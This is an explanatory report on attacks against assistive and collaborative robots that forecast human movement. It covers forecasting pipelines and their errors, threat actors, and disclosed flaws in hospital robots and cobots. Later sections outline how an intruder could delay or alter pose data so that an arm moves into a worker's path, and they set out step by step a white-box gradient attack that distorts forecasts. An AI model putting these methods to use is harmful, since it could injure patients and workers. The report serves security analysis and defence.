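# Vulnerabilities of assistive and collaborative robots that forecast human movement

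## What do these robots forecast, and what do they do with the forecast?

Assistive and collaborative robots work within reach of people, without the fence that surrounds a conventional industrial robot. Some react only to where a person is now. Others use a forecasting model, also called a predictor, which takes a person's recent movement and predicts where the person, or one of their limbs, will be over the next fraction of a second or the next few seconds. The robot plans its own motion around that forecast, so anyone who can make the forecast wrong, by corrupting the data or just by moving in a misleading way, has some influence over where the robot goes.

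For example, a delivery robot might be carrying medication down a hospital corridor when a nurse steps out of a side room and turns towards it. Which side the robot can pass her on depends on where she will be in two seconds. WNCG, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, calls such a hallway "semi-structured" because people move between fixed places such as the stockroom and the nurses' station.

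*Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* (Khan, Tumrani and colleagues, 2026) describes collaborative robots, or cobots, as sharing tasks and workspaces with people and taking on the repetitive, heavy or hazardous part of the job. For example, a cobot at an assembly bench might hold out a part while a worker reaches across it for a screwdriver. The robot's arm can keep moving if the worker's hand is about to withdraw, but it should slow down or go round the hand if the hand is about to come closer.

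A patient relearning to walk may wear a powered exoskeleton, a frame with motors at the hips or knees. This robot is strapped to the patient, so it can't keep its distance. As the patient begins a step, the controller uses joint sensors or electrical signals from the muscles to estimate how the leg is about to swing, and adds force in time with the movement.

### From sensor to motor

The cobot is the clearest example of the whole process, from forecasting a person's movement to using the forecast. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, that works as follows.

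1. Cameras film the workspace at 25 frames a second. On the physical robot, a single camera records both colour and depth.
2. Body-tracking software marks 13 joints in each image and works out where each one lies in space. The result is a stick figure, which the field calls a pose.
3. The forecasting model takes the last 50 poses (two seconds) and outputs the next ten (0.4 seconds), with a sphere around each joint that should contain its true position.
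4. A planner proposes the arm's next movement.
5. A safety layer adds an emergency stop to the end of that movement and compares the whole of it with the space that the person could occupy according to the forecast. If the two overlap, the arm carries on with the last movement that passed the check, which itself ends in a standstill.
6. Controllers turn the approved movement into motor commands.

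Two monitors reject unfamiliar images and movements, but otherwise each stage uses whatever the previous stage produces. The forecasting model receives only the stick figure, not the image, so if the tracking software misplaces an elbow, the forecast starts from the wrong position.

Stage 5 is unusual because the forecast in the chain above feeds the safety layer itself, so a bad forecast can affect whether the robot stops, as well as what it plans. According to Thumm and colleagues, industry today relies on safety zones, where the robot stops when somebody enters a predefined area, regardless of any forecast. The team ran the system on a real Franka arm with a real operator and reports that the arm stopped before the operator could reach it "in all tested instances", but the paper doesn't give the number of instances.

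A delivery robot has the same chain with different parts. Typically, a laser scanner measures distances, tracking software groups the readings into moving people, and the planner produces a route for the robot to drive. In an exoskeleton, the sensors are on the wearer, and the last stage applies a torque at a joint.

### Poses, paths and intentions

Pose forecasting takes a short sequence of the 3D positions of a person's joints and predicts the sequence that follows. In *Enhancing Robotic Collaborative Tasks Through Contextual Human Motion Prediction and Intention Inference*, Laplaza, Moreno and Sanfeliu (2024) use five seconds of upper-body movement to predict the next two and a half. They also give their model the positions of the robot's hand and any obstacles, reasoning that people move differently when a robot is nearby.

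Many predictors output joint positions only relative to the body. Such a forecast can show how a person's arm will bend, but not that the person is walking towards the robot. A robot that has to stay out of the way needs an absolute forecast, which includes the person's movement through the room. *Scriboora* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, 2025) classifies 12 of 17 recent predictors as body-relative.

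Path forecasting treats a walking person as a single point on the floor and predicts where that point will be over the next few seconds. This is usually enough for the nurse in the corridor.

Intention inference outputs a label for what the person is trying to do, instead of a position. In the handover task of Laplaza and colleagues, where a person gives an object to a robot, the labels are collaborative, neutral, gesture and adversarial. "Adversarial" here means that the person walks up to the robot and then keeps the object, not that anyone is hacking it. Ten volunteers acted out the uncooperative behaviour on instruction, so the model's training data may not match how people behave when they are really reluctant.

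On a production line, the useful label to predict is often the next step of the job. Asad, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Framework for Responsive and Explainable Robotic Assistance with Intention Prediction*, infer that step using language models that also process images, guided by a written work procedure. In offline tests on recordings, the system's combined accuracy score (F1) rose by more than 20 points when it also received a memory of earlier steps and the tracked locations of objects. Inferred intentions evidently depend on much more than the person's movement, and each extra input adds a possible source of error.

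### How far off the forecasts are

The standard yardstick for pose forecasts is mean joint error, which papers abbreviate as MPJPE (mean per joint position error). For a forecast of time *t* it is

$$\mathrm{MPJPE}_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lVert \hat{p}_{t,j}-p_{t,j}\rVert$$

where *J* is the number of joints, *p̂* the predicted 3D position of joint *j* and *p* its true position. In words: measure how far each predicted joint lies from the real one, and average. The result comes in millimetres.

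The field's usual test is Human3.6M, a set of motion-capture recordings of actors performing 15 activities. Thumm and colleagues collected the published figures for four standard predictors. The predictors' errors are 9.6 to 10.4 mm at 80 ms ahead and 57 to 59 mm at 400 ms. Simply assuming that the person will hold the last pose gives errors of 24 mm and 88 mm.

Errors are much larger at 1,000 ms, and they depend on whether the body's own displacement is included. *Breaking the Passive Learning Trap* (2025), which excludes it, lists errors between 109 and 148 mm for an earlier predictor called HMR. Bermuth and colleagues included it when they retrained 17 predictors under identical conditions, and got errors from 148 to 301 mm. Assuming that the person holds their last pose also gives an error of 301 mm, so the worst of the 17 did no better. Ridge regression, a classical statistical method,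 had an error of 185 mm and beat seven of the 17. The best result, 143 mm, came from a model that the team had adapted from speech recognition.

A good absolute forecast one second ahead misses by about the length of a hand, even with clean motion-capture input. In a ward or factory, the input comes from cameras and tracking software instead. Bermuth and colleagues found that poses from such software make the forecasts substantially worse, although retraining on the noisy poses recovers some of the lost accuracy. Published figures also warrant some suspicion, because the team could successfully train and score only five of the 21 methods it audited using the code their developers had released.

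Forecasts are also sometimes much worse than their average error suggests. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Falqueto, Basei and colleagues, 2026) compared three predictors on recordings of assembly work, forecasting about two seconds ahead and averaging the error over the whole forecast. The oldest technique, which sorts past gestures into clusters and picks the closest, had a mean joint error of 71.6 mm. Two neural networks, TransFusion and Graph-Mixer, had mean errors of 100.8 and 111.3 mm. This is not very surprising, since the work repeats the same few gestures. The largest errors matter more for safety, and one error in twenty exceeded 182 mm with clustering, 251 mm with TransFusion and 344 mm with Graph-Mixer. These errors occurred without any attack, so claims about how far an attack can push a forecast need to be compared with ordinary errors that can exceed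 a third of a metre. The team has tested robot planning based on these forecasts only in preliminary simulations.

### Why forecast at all

These robots forecast movement because they take time to react. Thumm and colleagues' pipeline takes a median of 66 ms to process a frame on a desktop computer with a top-end graphics card. ISO 13855, a safety standard that engineers use to calculate safe distances from machines, assumes that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second. At that speed, a hand travels 13 cm while the computer processes the frame, before the arm begins to brake.

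A robot can plan around people without a forecast by assuming the worst case, in which every part of the body might move at 2 metres per second in any direction. This is safe but wastes a lot of space. On the Human3.6M recordings, the forecast regions of Thumm and colleagues had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case regions, which leaves the arm more room to work. However, about 16 in 100,000 true joint positions fell outside the forecast regions, compared with 0.5 in 100,000 for the worst-case regions.

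*Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the gain shows up on a physical robot. A FANUC industrial arm fetched a computer disk and a memory module while a person close by made four prescribed hand movements, under instructions to ignore the robot. A depth camera tracked the person's right wrist about 20 times a second, and the predictors forecast its position three measurements ahead, or roughly 0.15 seconds. The experiment ran 80 trials with each of four predictors and another 80 with no forecast. In the table, "Adapting" means that the model kept adjusting to the person during the trial. The efficiency score compares the arm's average distance from its target without human interference to its average distance during the trial, and higher is better.

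| Condition | Mean forecast error (m) | Mean closest distance between person and robot (m) | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | 0.255 | 0.659 |
| Linear model, fixed | 0.468 | 0.921 | 0.354 |
| Linear model, adapting | 0.145 | 0.558 | 0.574 |
| Neural network, fixed | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.398 |
| Neural network, adapting | 0.121 | 0.560 | 0.547 |

Every predictor at least doubled the average gap, which without a forecast was smaller than the 0.3 m that the team treats as the minimum for safety. The abstract states that prediction "significantly enhanced the collaboration efficiency", but in the table the robot scored highest for efficiency with no forecast at all. Its efficiency was 17% lower with the adapting neural network, which the team considers the best of the four predictors. The data indicate that forecasting trades efficiency for a larger gap, and that this trade-off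 improves when the forecast is more accurate. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, so it is hard to know how far this finding generalises.

The fixed linear model was by far the worst predictor, off by nearly half a metre. In this set-up, that accidental error kept the robot farther from the person than any other model did. An attacker could just as well choose an error that brings the robot closer, by placing the predicted hand away from the real one.

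A more recent test forecast movement further ahead. Murugesan, Mathiazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human–Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT\**, used a digital twin, a simulation that runs in step with live data. A depth camera captured the human poses, but the robot, a UR16e arm doing a pick-and-place job, existed only in software. The predictor used three seconds of movement to forecast the next second for 15 body joints. Software then converted the predicted distances between arm and body into a risk score. Whenever the score passed a threshold, the arm paused and a planner searched for another route. The search took between 0.1 and 2 seconds.

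The trials covered a person standing near the robot's base, a person walking past and a person whose joints were partly hidden from the camera. The smallest gap in any trial was 275 mm. The paper gives the number of trials as 50 in some places and 60 in others (three scenarios, 20 repetitions each). It also reports "100%" proactive avoidance, meaning that the system replanned in every case where the forecaster had predicted an intrusion. This shows that the planner follows the forecast, but it doesn't measure how often the forecaster missed an intrusion, which is the failure an attacker would want to cause. The team did not run the same scenarios without a forecast, so the results don't show how much the forecast contributed to the 275 mm gap.

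There have also been small tests with real people and real robots. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a UR5e arm handed an object to an operator while a sensor tracked the operator's right hand and a neural network predicted its position one second ahead. The arm adjusted its path to avoid that hand and delivered the object to the left hand, whose position was not forecast. In *AToM* (2025), ten people with no experience of the robot each did 20 rounds of walking through a doorway that a wheeled robot also had to pass through, with no collisions. The robot moved more efficiently once a participant had settled into a habit, such as always going first. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position and speed, but hospital corridors don't have such systems.

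### Which robots on sale use forecasts

Less is public about products than about prototypes. Among hospital robots, the most informative record is for Moxi, a wheeled, one-armed robot from Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, that carries supplies and medication for nurses. The early version seems to have reacted to measured obstacles rather than to forecasts of movement. IEEE Spectrum's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* describes a wheeled base bought from Fetch Robotics for its ready-made navigation and obstacle avoidance, and an early article in The Robot Report mentions navigation software based on ROS, a widely used open-source toolkit. These details don't rule out a forecast somewhere in the software.

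Diligent says the second version of its robot, Moxi 2.0, can "reason, predict, and adapt" and steer pre-emptively around beds and wheelchairs (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). AWS, which supplied the computing for training, describes a vision-language-action model, a network that links the robot's camera images to its actions. Hospitals began to receive Moxi 2.0 in August 2026. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, says the first version often had to move conservatively among fast-moving people, while the new one can move "with more confidence". The company attributes this to a "world model" that learns from the whole fleet.

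Diligent does not disclose in that announcement whether Moxi 2.0 forecasts where people will walk. It uses "predict" as a marketing word, without stating what the software predicts, how far ahead, or with what error. There may also be no separate forecast, because a network that goes straight from camera images to wheel commands can anticipate people's movements without producing a predicted path that an engineer could log and check.

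For cobots, the best available source is Thumm and colleagues, who state that safety today relies on stop zones, which respond to measured presence. Their statement covers the industry in general and names no products. It would still be true if a maker ran a learned forecast on top of such a zone to make the arm move more smoothly. Neither Moxi nor the stop zones indicate what a commercial exoskeleton computes. The experiments with forecasting robots therefore mostly involve research systems, and for the most part only the makers know how closely their products resemble those systems.

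### The vocabulary of attacks

Research on attacking such models uses terms from machine-learning security, for which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy. A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the data a model receives while in use, such as a few millimetres added to a wrist position. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data used to train the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

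The remaining two terms describe what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to assess the worst case. A large change to a forecast in a white-box attack therefore shows how fragile the model is, but an intruder on a hospital network may achieve much less.

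## Who could reach the forecasting system, and by what route?

A researcher in a laboratory can add a few millimetres to a wrist position in the data because they control both the data and the model. An attacker on a ward or production line would first need access to that data, which most people near the robot don't have. These people can still walk or reach in front of the robot's cameras, and the forecast depends on what the cameras record.

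Security engineers usually begin by listing who comes into contact with a machine and where they could get in. The University of York's *Cobots threat modelling* does this for cobots, and its "actors" include other computer systems as well as people. The table below does the same for robots that forecast movement. The motives it lists are guesses at what could tempt people in a hospital or factory.

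| Who | Access they already have | What they could want | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or worker | Daily contact with the robot and time to learn its habits; with an exoskeleton, the sensors on their own body | Priority over others, a slower work pace, more help from the motors | Their own movement; on an exoskeleton, also how the sensors sit |
| Bystander | A place in the robot's view, with no login | Right of way, a stopped robot, amusement, the contents of its drawers | Their own movement, and objects in the robot's path |
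| Insider (technician, trainer, administrator) | Logins, ports and settings, and often the job of teaching the robot new tasks | Theft of medication, sabotage, injury, less work | Camera calibration, training examples, software, the thresholds for slowing and stopping |
| Data or software supplier | The recordings, trained models or updates that the maker installs | Sabotage or surveillance; nothing at all, if the fault is carelessness | The forecasting model, before the robot reaches the site |
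| Network intruder | A foothold on the hospital or factory network | Ransom, surveillance, theft, injury | Anything that travels as data, including images, poses, settings and motor commands |

The same person can belong in several rows. A nurse is a bystander when the robot passes her in the corridor, a user when it delivers medication to her, and an insider if she has a login for the robot fleet.

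A bystander with physical access to a robot can also break into it. Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Hazards*, explain that most robots contain at least two networks. The external one, used to operate the robot, typically has some encryption and authentication. The internal one, which links the sensors to the motors and the controller, often has none, so anyone who can physically reach it could disrupt the robot. This description dates from 2018, and the team works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, but physical access is still easy to get. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of security research on humanoid robots, call them "perimeter-less assets" because anybody in a hospital or factory can walk up to one.

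### Attacks with no bug to patch

Most robot security research concerns hardware, software or networks. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) argues that a robot's behaviour is a separate attack surface.

In one of Colledanchise's examples, a domestic robot is bringing drugs home from a pharmacy when two criminals block its path with cardboard boxes. Each time the robot plans a new route, they move the boxes, until it drives into an alley, where they steal it. Every component works as designed, because the boxes and the free space beside them are real. There is therefore no flaw to patch, and the thieves need no computer skills. Colledanchise expects such an attack to be hard for software to recognise.

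He divides attacks on a robot's behaviour into four classes, according to whether the person means harm and whether they act on the robot physically or through its programming. The paper doesn't discuss forecasts of human movement, but each class has a counterpart in attacks on those forecasts.

- Intentional physical attacks include the theft with the boxes. Against a forecast, the equivalent is a person who strides towards the robot and turns away once it has braked.
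- Unintentional physical attacks arise from innocent behaviour that the robot misreads. Colledanchise imagines a police drone that fires a Taser at a woman playing with an airsoft rifle. On a much smaller scale, a nurse who starts across a corridor, remembers something and turns back will also mislead a robot.
- Intentional programming attacks misuse the robot's code or the means of giving it instructions. In his example, a nurse in an eldercare facility teaches a robot to lift patients by demonstrating the movement, and deliberately demonstrates one that hurts them. A person who supplies misleading movements as training data for a predictor would be doing much the same.
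- Unintentional programming attacks are mistakes, such as entering a number in the wrong unit. If an installer feeds 50 poses a second into a predictor trained on 25, everybody will appear to move at half their real speed.

Colledanchise expects the accidental kinds to be the most frequent, since robots will have many more inexperienced users than attackers. This seems right for forecasting too, because people can change direction halfway across a corridor without meaning to mislead the robot.

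His evidence is thin, however, and most of the examples are invented. He did show Google's image-recognition service a printed picture of a fire extinguisher, which it labelled as a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence, so an arsonist could perhaps fool a surveillance robot by replacing real extinguishers with printouts. He also says he tried the obstacle trick on a current navigation system, but he doesn't say how many times. The boundaries between his classes are also loose. An intruder who tampers with the robot's code commits an "intentional programming attack", which is hard to tell apart from the ordinary software attacks he sets aside. The theft with the boxes is still a good argument that a robot with no software flaws can be exploited.

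Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, proposes a framework that covers voice assistants, service robots, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons. Elsayed groups attackers by their position, whereas Colledanchise focuses on their intent. A nearby attacker manipulates sounds, images or surroundings. A network-based attacker intercepts, changes or replays messages. A third kind works through a compromised device, such as an insecure smart-home gadget connected to the robot. Elsayed also identifies four places where a system should not automatically trust what it receives: the interface with the user, the link to the cloud, services from other companies, and the robot's own pipeline from perception to movement. A forecasting model sits in the middle of that pipeline, where Elsayed warns that an error can lead to unsafe motion.

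The framework fits a network intruder better than it fits a patient or a bystander. Elsayed's sensor attacks work by making the robot perceive something false. A person who feints towards a robot does no such thing, because the cameras can record their position to the centimetre and the forecast will still be wrong. Elsayed also assumes that authenticated users are trustworthy, which leaves little room for a patient who is properly logged in and wants more than their share of the robot's help. (The list of threat actors does include malicious insiders.)

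For assistive robots, Elsayed rates sensor spoofing and adversarial inputs to perception as highly likely and highly dangerous, but rates command injection, in which an attacker alters the orders sent to the motors, as only of medium likelihood. These ratings are judgements not based on incident data, and Elsayed calls for empirical work to check them. By contrast, almost all the flaws that researchers have published in real products concern access and commands, though this may only reflect what security companies know how to look for.

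### What researchers found in hospital and service robots

The best-documented case is the TUG, a wheeled cabinet made by Aethon that carries medicine, meals and supplies around hospitals. It can carry up to 600 kg and moves at just under 3 km/h, a slow walk, according to Sophos' *Five critical bugs fixed in automatic hospital robot control system*. A central computer called the Home Base Server gives the robots their orders and communicates with lifts.

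In late 2021, Cynerio, a company that sells security for hospital devices, was setting up its product for a customer when a researcher noticed odd network traffic from a lift. The trail led to the Home Base Server. Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022) describes five flaws in it, and CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, scores their severity on a scale that ends at 10:

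- The worst flaw, at 9.8, let anyone who could reach the server over the network take control of the robots without logging in.
- Another, at 8.2, let an outsider create administrator accounts and change or delete existing ones.
- A third, also at 8.2, exposed users' passwords in hashed (scrambled) form.
- Two flaws at 7.6 let an attacker plant malicious code in the server's web pages, where it would run in the browser of a member of staff.

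CISA lists the effects as denial of service, "full control of robot functions" and exposure of sensitive information. According to Cynerio, an intruder could steer a robot and set its speed, cancel its tasks, send it into a lift, open its medication drawers, look through its camera, and switch off its navigation laser.

Cynerio showed at least part of this on robots in service. The customer's server was not connected to the internet, but Cynerio found several other hospitals whose servers were, and says it could control the robots at each of them from its laboratory. It says its researchers did not carry out most of the harmful actions because they would have been dangerous. Cynerio therefore did not test whether it could crash a robot into a patient, and it is unclear whether the TUG's obstacle sensors would have prevented this. Cynerio has a commercial interest in alarming hospitals, but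 Aethon confirmed which versions had the flaws.

Aethon fixed all five in Version 24 of the server software and, according to CISA, checked every site to make sure that firewalls were active. At some hospitals the fix also required new firmware and an operating system update on the robots. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022) passed the warning on to American hospitals on 13 April 2022, with the advice to keep such systems off the internet and separate from the business network. (HC3 is the US health department's cybersecurity centre.)

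CISA knew of no public exploits for these flaws, which suggests that tools for attacking them were not circulating at the time. It is weaker evidence that nobody ever broke in, particularly because Cynerio believes the robots could not run the monitoring software that hospitals install on ordinary computers.

Similar disclosures followed in 2025. A researcher known as BobDaHacker found flaws in the service robots of Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company best known for its robot waiters. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025), an attacker could send the robots anywhere and make them carry out arbitrary commands. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (2025), which gives only the researcher's side, BobDaHacker adds that hospitals use these robots to deliver medicine, and complains that Pudu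 had no security contact and acted only once its customers heard about the problem.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on robots from Unitree, another Chinese maker. Red Hot Cyber's *Critical flaws in Chinese robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an attacker complete control and that one infected robot could infect others automatically. Because Bluetooth has a short range, the first attack could in principle have come from a bystander with a phone or laptop. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) notes that robotics companies barely discuss security in public.

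Unitree's Go1 robot dog also provides the best example of the supplier route. ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* reports that every Go1 shipped with an undocumented remote-access channel, through which outsiders could potentially watch the camera feed or take control. The two researchers who found it did not claim to know whether Unitree had put it there on purpose. Customers who locked down the login would still have been exposed through this channel. Because the Go1 is a consumer robot, this case shows that the route exists, but not that any medical or industrial maker has left it open.

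Surve and colleagues, who drew on 89 studies, knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot. They found that research on the security of human–robot interaction lagged behind every other area.

### Cobots and industrial arms

Universal Robots makes some of the most widely used cobots. Its advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs on the robot's controller. One of the software's network services passed outside text to the operating system without checking it properly, so an attacker could run commands of their choice on the controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Three days later, CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) warned that attackers could bypass authentication and execute code.

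An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the owner has switched on the service in question and the attacker can reach it. A company firewall normally blocks access from the internet, but in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who discovered the flaw, says that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so getting a first foothold "may not be difficult". She considers control of a single cobot the mildest outcome and control of a whole fleet the worst. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, and nobody had reported an attack to CISA when the advisory appeared.

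Sources disagree about whether an intruder who controls a cobot's software can also defeat the safety functions that protect people nearby. Olesen, who speaks for Universal Robots in Design Engineering, says that an attacker could not make today's cobots strike workers, because independent safety-rated functions keep the protective stops and the limits on speed and force in place even if the main controller is compromised. However, SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that the security firm IOActive remotely changed a cobot's safety settings in 2017, after finding nearly 50 flaws in robots from six makers, including Universal Robots. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues complained a year later that Universal Robots had apparently not fixed the flaws reported to it.

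The 2017 demonstration involved much older software, so it doesn't refute Olesen. But it shows that "independent" is a claim about a particular design, and someone outside the company needs to test that claim. Even if he is right, limits on speed and force only make contact with the arm less harmful and don't stop an intruder from moving it to where somebody's hand is.

Researchers have also attacked a conventional industrial arm, ABB's IRB140. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Threats on Robotic Platforms* (Ahmad Yousef, AlMajali and colleagues, 2018) summarises an experimental study by Quarta and colleagues, who found several software flaws in the main computer of the arm's controller. The flaws were in network services that the robot needs to operate, so an owner could not turn those services off. Trend Micro's *Rogue Robots* describes five classes of attack that an intruder could carry out after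 exploiting such weaknesses in an industrial robot, and stresses that these robots must be accurate as well as safe.

A robot that forecasts human movement also needs its controller to estimate its own arm's position accurately. If an intruder corrupts that estimate, the planner will miscalculate the distance between the arm and the person, even when the forecast is perfect.

Ahmad Yousef and colleagues attacked a PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot, both in simulation and on the physical machine. They targeted the connection between the robot and the operator's software. In some tests they changed the robot's behavior by modifying its commands, and in others they made it stop responding to the operator.

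### From a hijacked robot to a false forecast

None of these disclosures involves a forecasting model, so any account of what an intruder could do to one is inference. The possible effects depend on which computer the intruder has reached.

The crudest attack is to cut off the forecasting system's input. On the TUG, an intruder could switch off the navigation laser. On a delivery robot that tracks people with such a laser, this would leave the forecasting system with no data about them. A sensibly designed robot stops when its laser is off, so the attack would probably just strand it, which may be enough for someone seeking a ransom.

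Delaying the input is less conspicuous. If an intruder holds back every camera frame by 100 milliseconds without changing its time stamp, the forecast starts from where the person was that much earlier. At the speed that ISO 13855 assumes, a hand moves 20 cm in that time. The intruder wouldn't need to know anything about the forecasting model, and each frame would be genuine.

An intruder who can write to the stream of poses has the most freedom. Each forecast in the cobot system of Thumm and colleagues uses only 1,950 numbers (50 poses of 13 joints in three dimensions), few enough to alter easily in transit. The intruder could shift a wrist sideways, hide an approaching person or add one who isn't there. Small, carefully calculated changes might do disproportionate damage, a possibility that experiments on recorded movement have explored.

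An attacker could also leave the input alone and interfere with whatever surrounds it. An intruder with administrator rights could replace the file that contains the forecasting model, or raise the risk score at which the arm pauses. The 2017 tampering with a cobot's safety settings is a close precedent for changing the risk score. If the path forecast relies on a map of doors and nurses' stations, a false position for the robot itself would also affect the forecast. Ahmad Yousef and colleagues mention an experiment by Guerrero and colleagues, who used data from a real robot to study spoofing of the radio beacons that tell a wheeled robot where it is. This is the closest work described here to an attack on a forecast's inputs, although the beacons located the robot and not a person.

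The Universal Robots flaw gave access to the arm's controller, but Thumm and colleagues ran their forecasts on a separate desktop computer. In a setup like theirs, an intruder on the controller could command the arm immediately but would have to break into the desktop computer as well to reach the poses. Mens's remark about factory networks without internal barriers suggests that this second break-in may often be feasible, but no published case shows anyone doing it.

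The disclosures do not cover attacks on the forecast, for mundane reasons. Nothing public indicates that the affected products contained a forecasting model to attack, and an intruder who can steer the robot directly gains little by misleading it about where people are going. The scoring system also gives researchers no reason to look further. The score has eight components, such as how easily an attacker gets in and whether they can read or change data. None concerns injury, so showing that a hijacked robot also misjudges people's movements would not raise the score. The worst TUG flaw and the 2026 Universal Robots flaw have identical ratings on all eight components.

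An intruder has reason to corrupt the forecast mainly when direct control is blocked or too easy to notice. If Olesen is right about independent safety functions, a command that breaks the speed limit will trigger a stop, but a false forecast could, without breaking any limit, send the arm through space that a worker's hand is about to enter. In a system like that of Thumm and colleagues, where the forecast also determines when the arm must stop, a false forecast could also delay the stop. Investigators might later mistake it for one of the large errors that predictors make without interference.

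Patients, workers and bystanders have no login or network access, so they cannot send the robot a command or edit a pose. Their own movement is the only input they fully control, and neither a firewall nor a software update removes that control.

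## How far can small changes in the measured movement distort a forecast?

In experiments on recorded movement, shifting the measured poses by a few millimetres more than tripled the error of some forecasts. Monitoring software has a fair chance of detecting an intruder who deletes a person from a robot's stream of poses, but shifts this small look much more like ordinary measurement noise. However, the attackers in these experiments knew the model's inner workings and could move every joint separately, which were both big advantages.

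Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiments on poses, published in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*. They attacked four predictors using three collections of recorded movement and did not use a robot.

### How the attack is calculated

The attacker starts from a recorded movement *X* and searches for an altered version *X′* that solves this problem:

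$$\max_{X'}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X'),Y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{phy}}(X,X')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert X'-X\rVert_\infty\le \varepsilon\, S(X)$$

Here *f* is the forecasting model and *Y* is the movement the person went on to make. The first term is the mean joint error over every frame of the forecast. The second is a penalty for unnatural movement, weighted by λ, which the team set to 0.5. The condition on the right is a hard limit on how far any single coordinate can move.

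Without the penalty, the altered person would seem to shake, and their limbs would stretch like elastic. One part of it therefore compares the velocity and acceleration of the joints before and after the change:

$$L_{\text{temp}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \dot X-\dot X'\rVert_2+\lVert \ddot X-\ddot X'\rVert_2\right)$$

The forces on a joint don't jump from one moment to the next, so its speed and acceleration should change smoothly. The other part compares bone lengths, because a forearm that changes length between frames is an obvious sign of tampering. The published formula adds up all the bone lengths before comparing them, so an overlong forearm could in theory cancel out a short shin. In practice, bone lengths changed by a millimetre or less on average.

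The limit has to suit recordings in different units and people in different postures, so Duan and colleagues set it at ε times the shortest side, *S(X)*, of a box that just fits around the body. This side averages about 330 mm in the Human3.6M recordings. Each coordinate can therefore move by up to about 3.3 mm in either direction at the smallest setting, ε = 0.01, and by up to about 16 mm at the largest, 0.05.

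The attack begins by adding a small random offset to every coordinate. It then repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. Feed the altered movement to the model and obtain a forecast.
2. Calculate the score, which is the forecast error minus the weighted penalty.
3. Work backwards through the model to find out, for each coordinate, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score. (This is the gradient.)
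4. Move every coordinate by a tenth of the permitted maximum, about 0.33 mm at the smallest setting, in whichever direction raises the score.
5. Pull any coordinate that has gone past the limit back to it.

Suppose that after ten rounds, the attack has shifted the left wrist's measured position 1 mm too far forward, and the gradient indicates that shifting it further forward would worsen the forecast. The attack then shifts it forward another third of a millimetre and also adjusts every other joint in every frame. Each adjustment has little effect on its own, but they all shift the forecast in the same direction.

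Step 3 makes this a white-box attack because it requires the model's weights. The score also requires *Y*, the true future movement, which is available for a recording but not during a live attack. An attacker could perhaps substitute the model's forecast from the unaltered movement, which is usually close to *Y*.

### What a few millimetres did to the forecasts

The Human3.6M test used eight sequences of each of 15 activities, all from the same actor. LTD (Learning Trajectory Dependency) represents the body as a graph of joints with learned connections between them. TrajectoryCNN is a convolutional network, which processes the sequence of poses much as image software processes a grid of pixels. HRI (History Repeats Itself) combines a graph with attention, which searches the person's earlier movement for passages similar to the current one. Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN also classifies the activity.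 The table gives the mean joint error, in millimetres, for forecasts 400 ms ahead.

| Model | Input frames | No attack | Smallest limit (about 3 mm) | Largest limit (about 16 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 10 | 61.3 | 154.6 | 220.6 |
| LTD | 50 | 66.7 | 100.8 | 192.0 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 10 | 60.6 | 208.0 | 328.1 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 50 | 58.6 | 193.3 | 382.9 |
| HRI | 50 | 58.3 | 178.2 | 281.9 |
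| Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN | 50 | 65.5 | 110.3 | 279.4 |

Assuming that a person will hold their last pose gives an error of 88 mm at this range, according to the published figures that Thumm and colleagues collected. The test sequences may differ, but all six attacked models had larger errors than that, even at the smallest limit, so a robot relying on one of them would have been better off with no forecasting model.

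Errors of about this size also occur without an attack. The predictors that Falqueto and colleagues tested made them about one time in twenty, though they were forecasting about two seconds ahead. The attack makes such errors typical, even in forecasts over a much shorter time, and could let an attacker choose when they occur.

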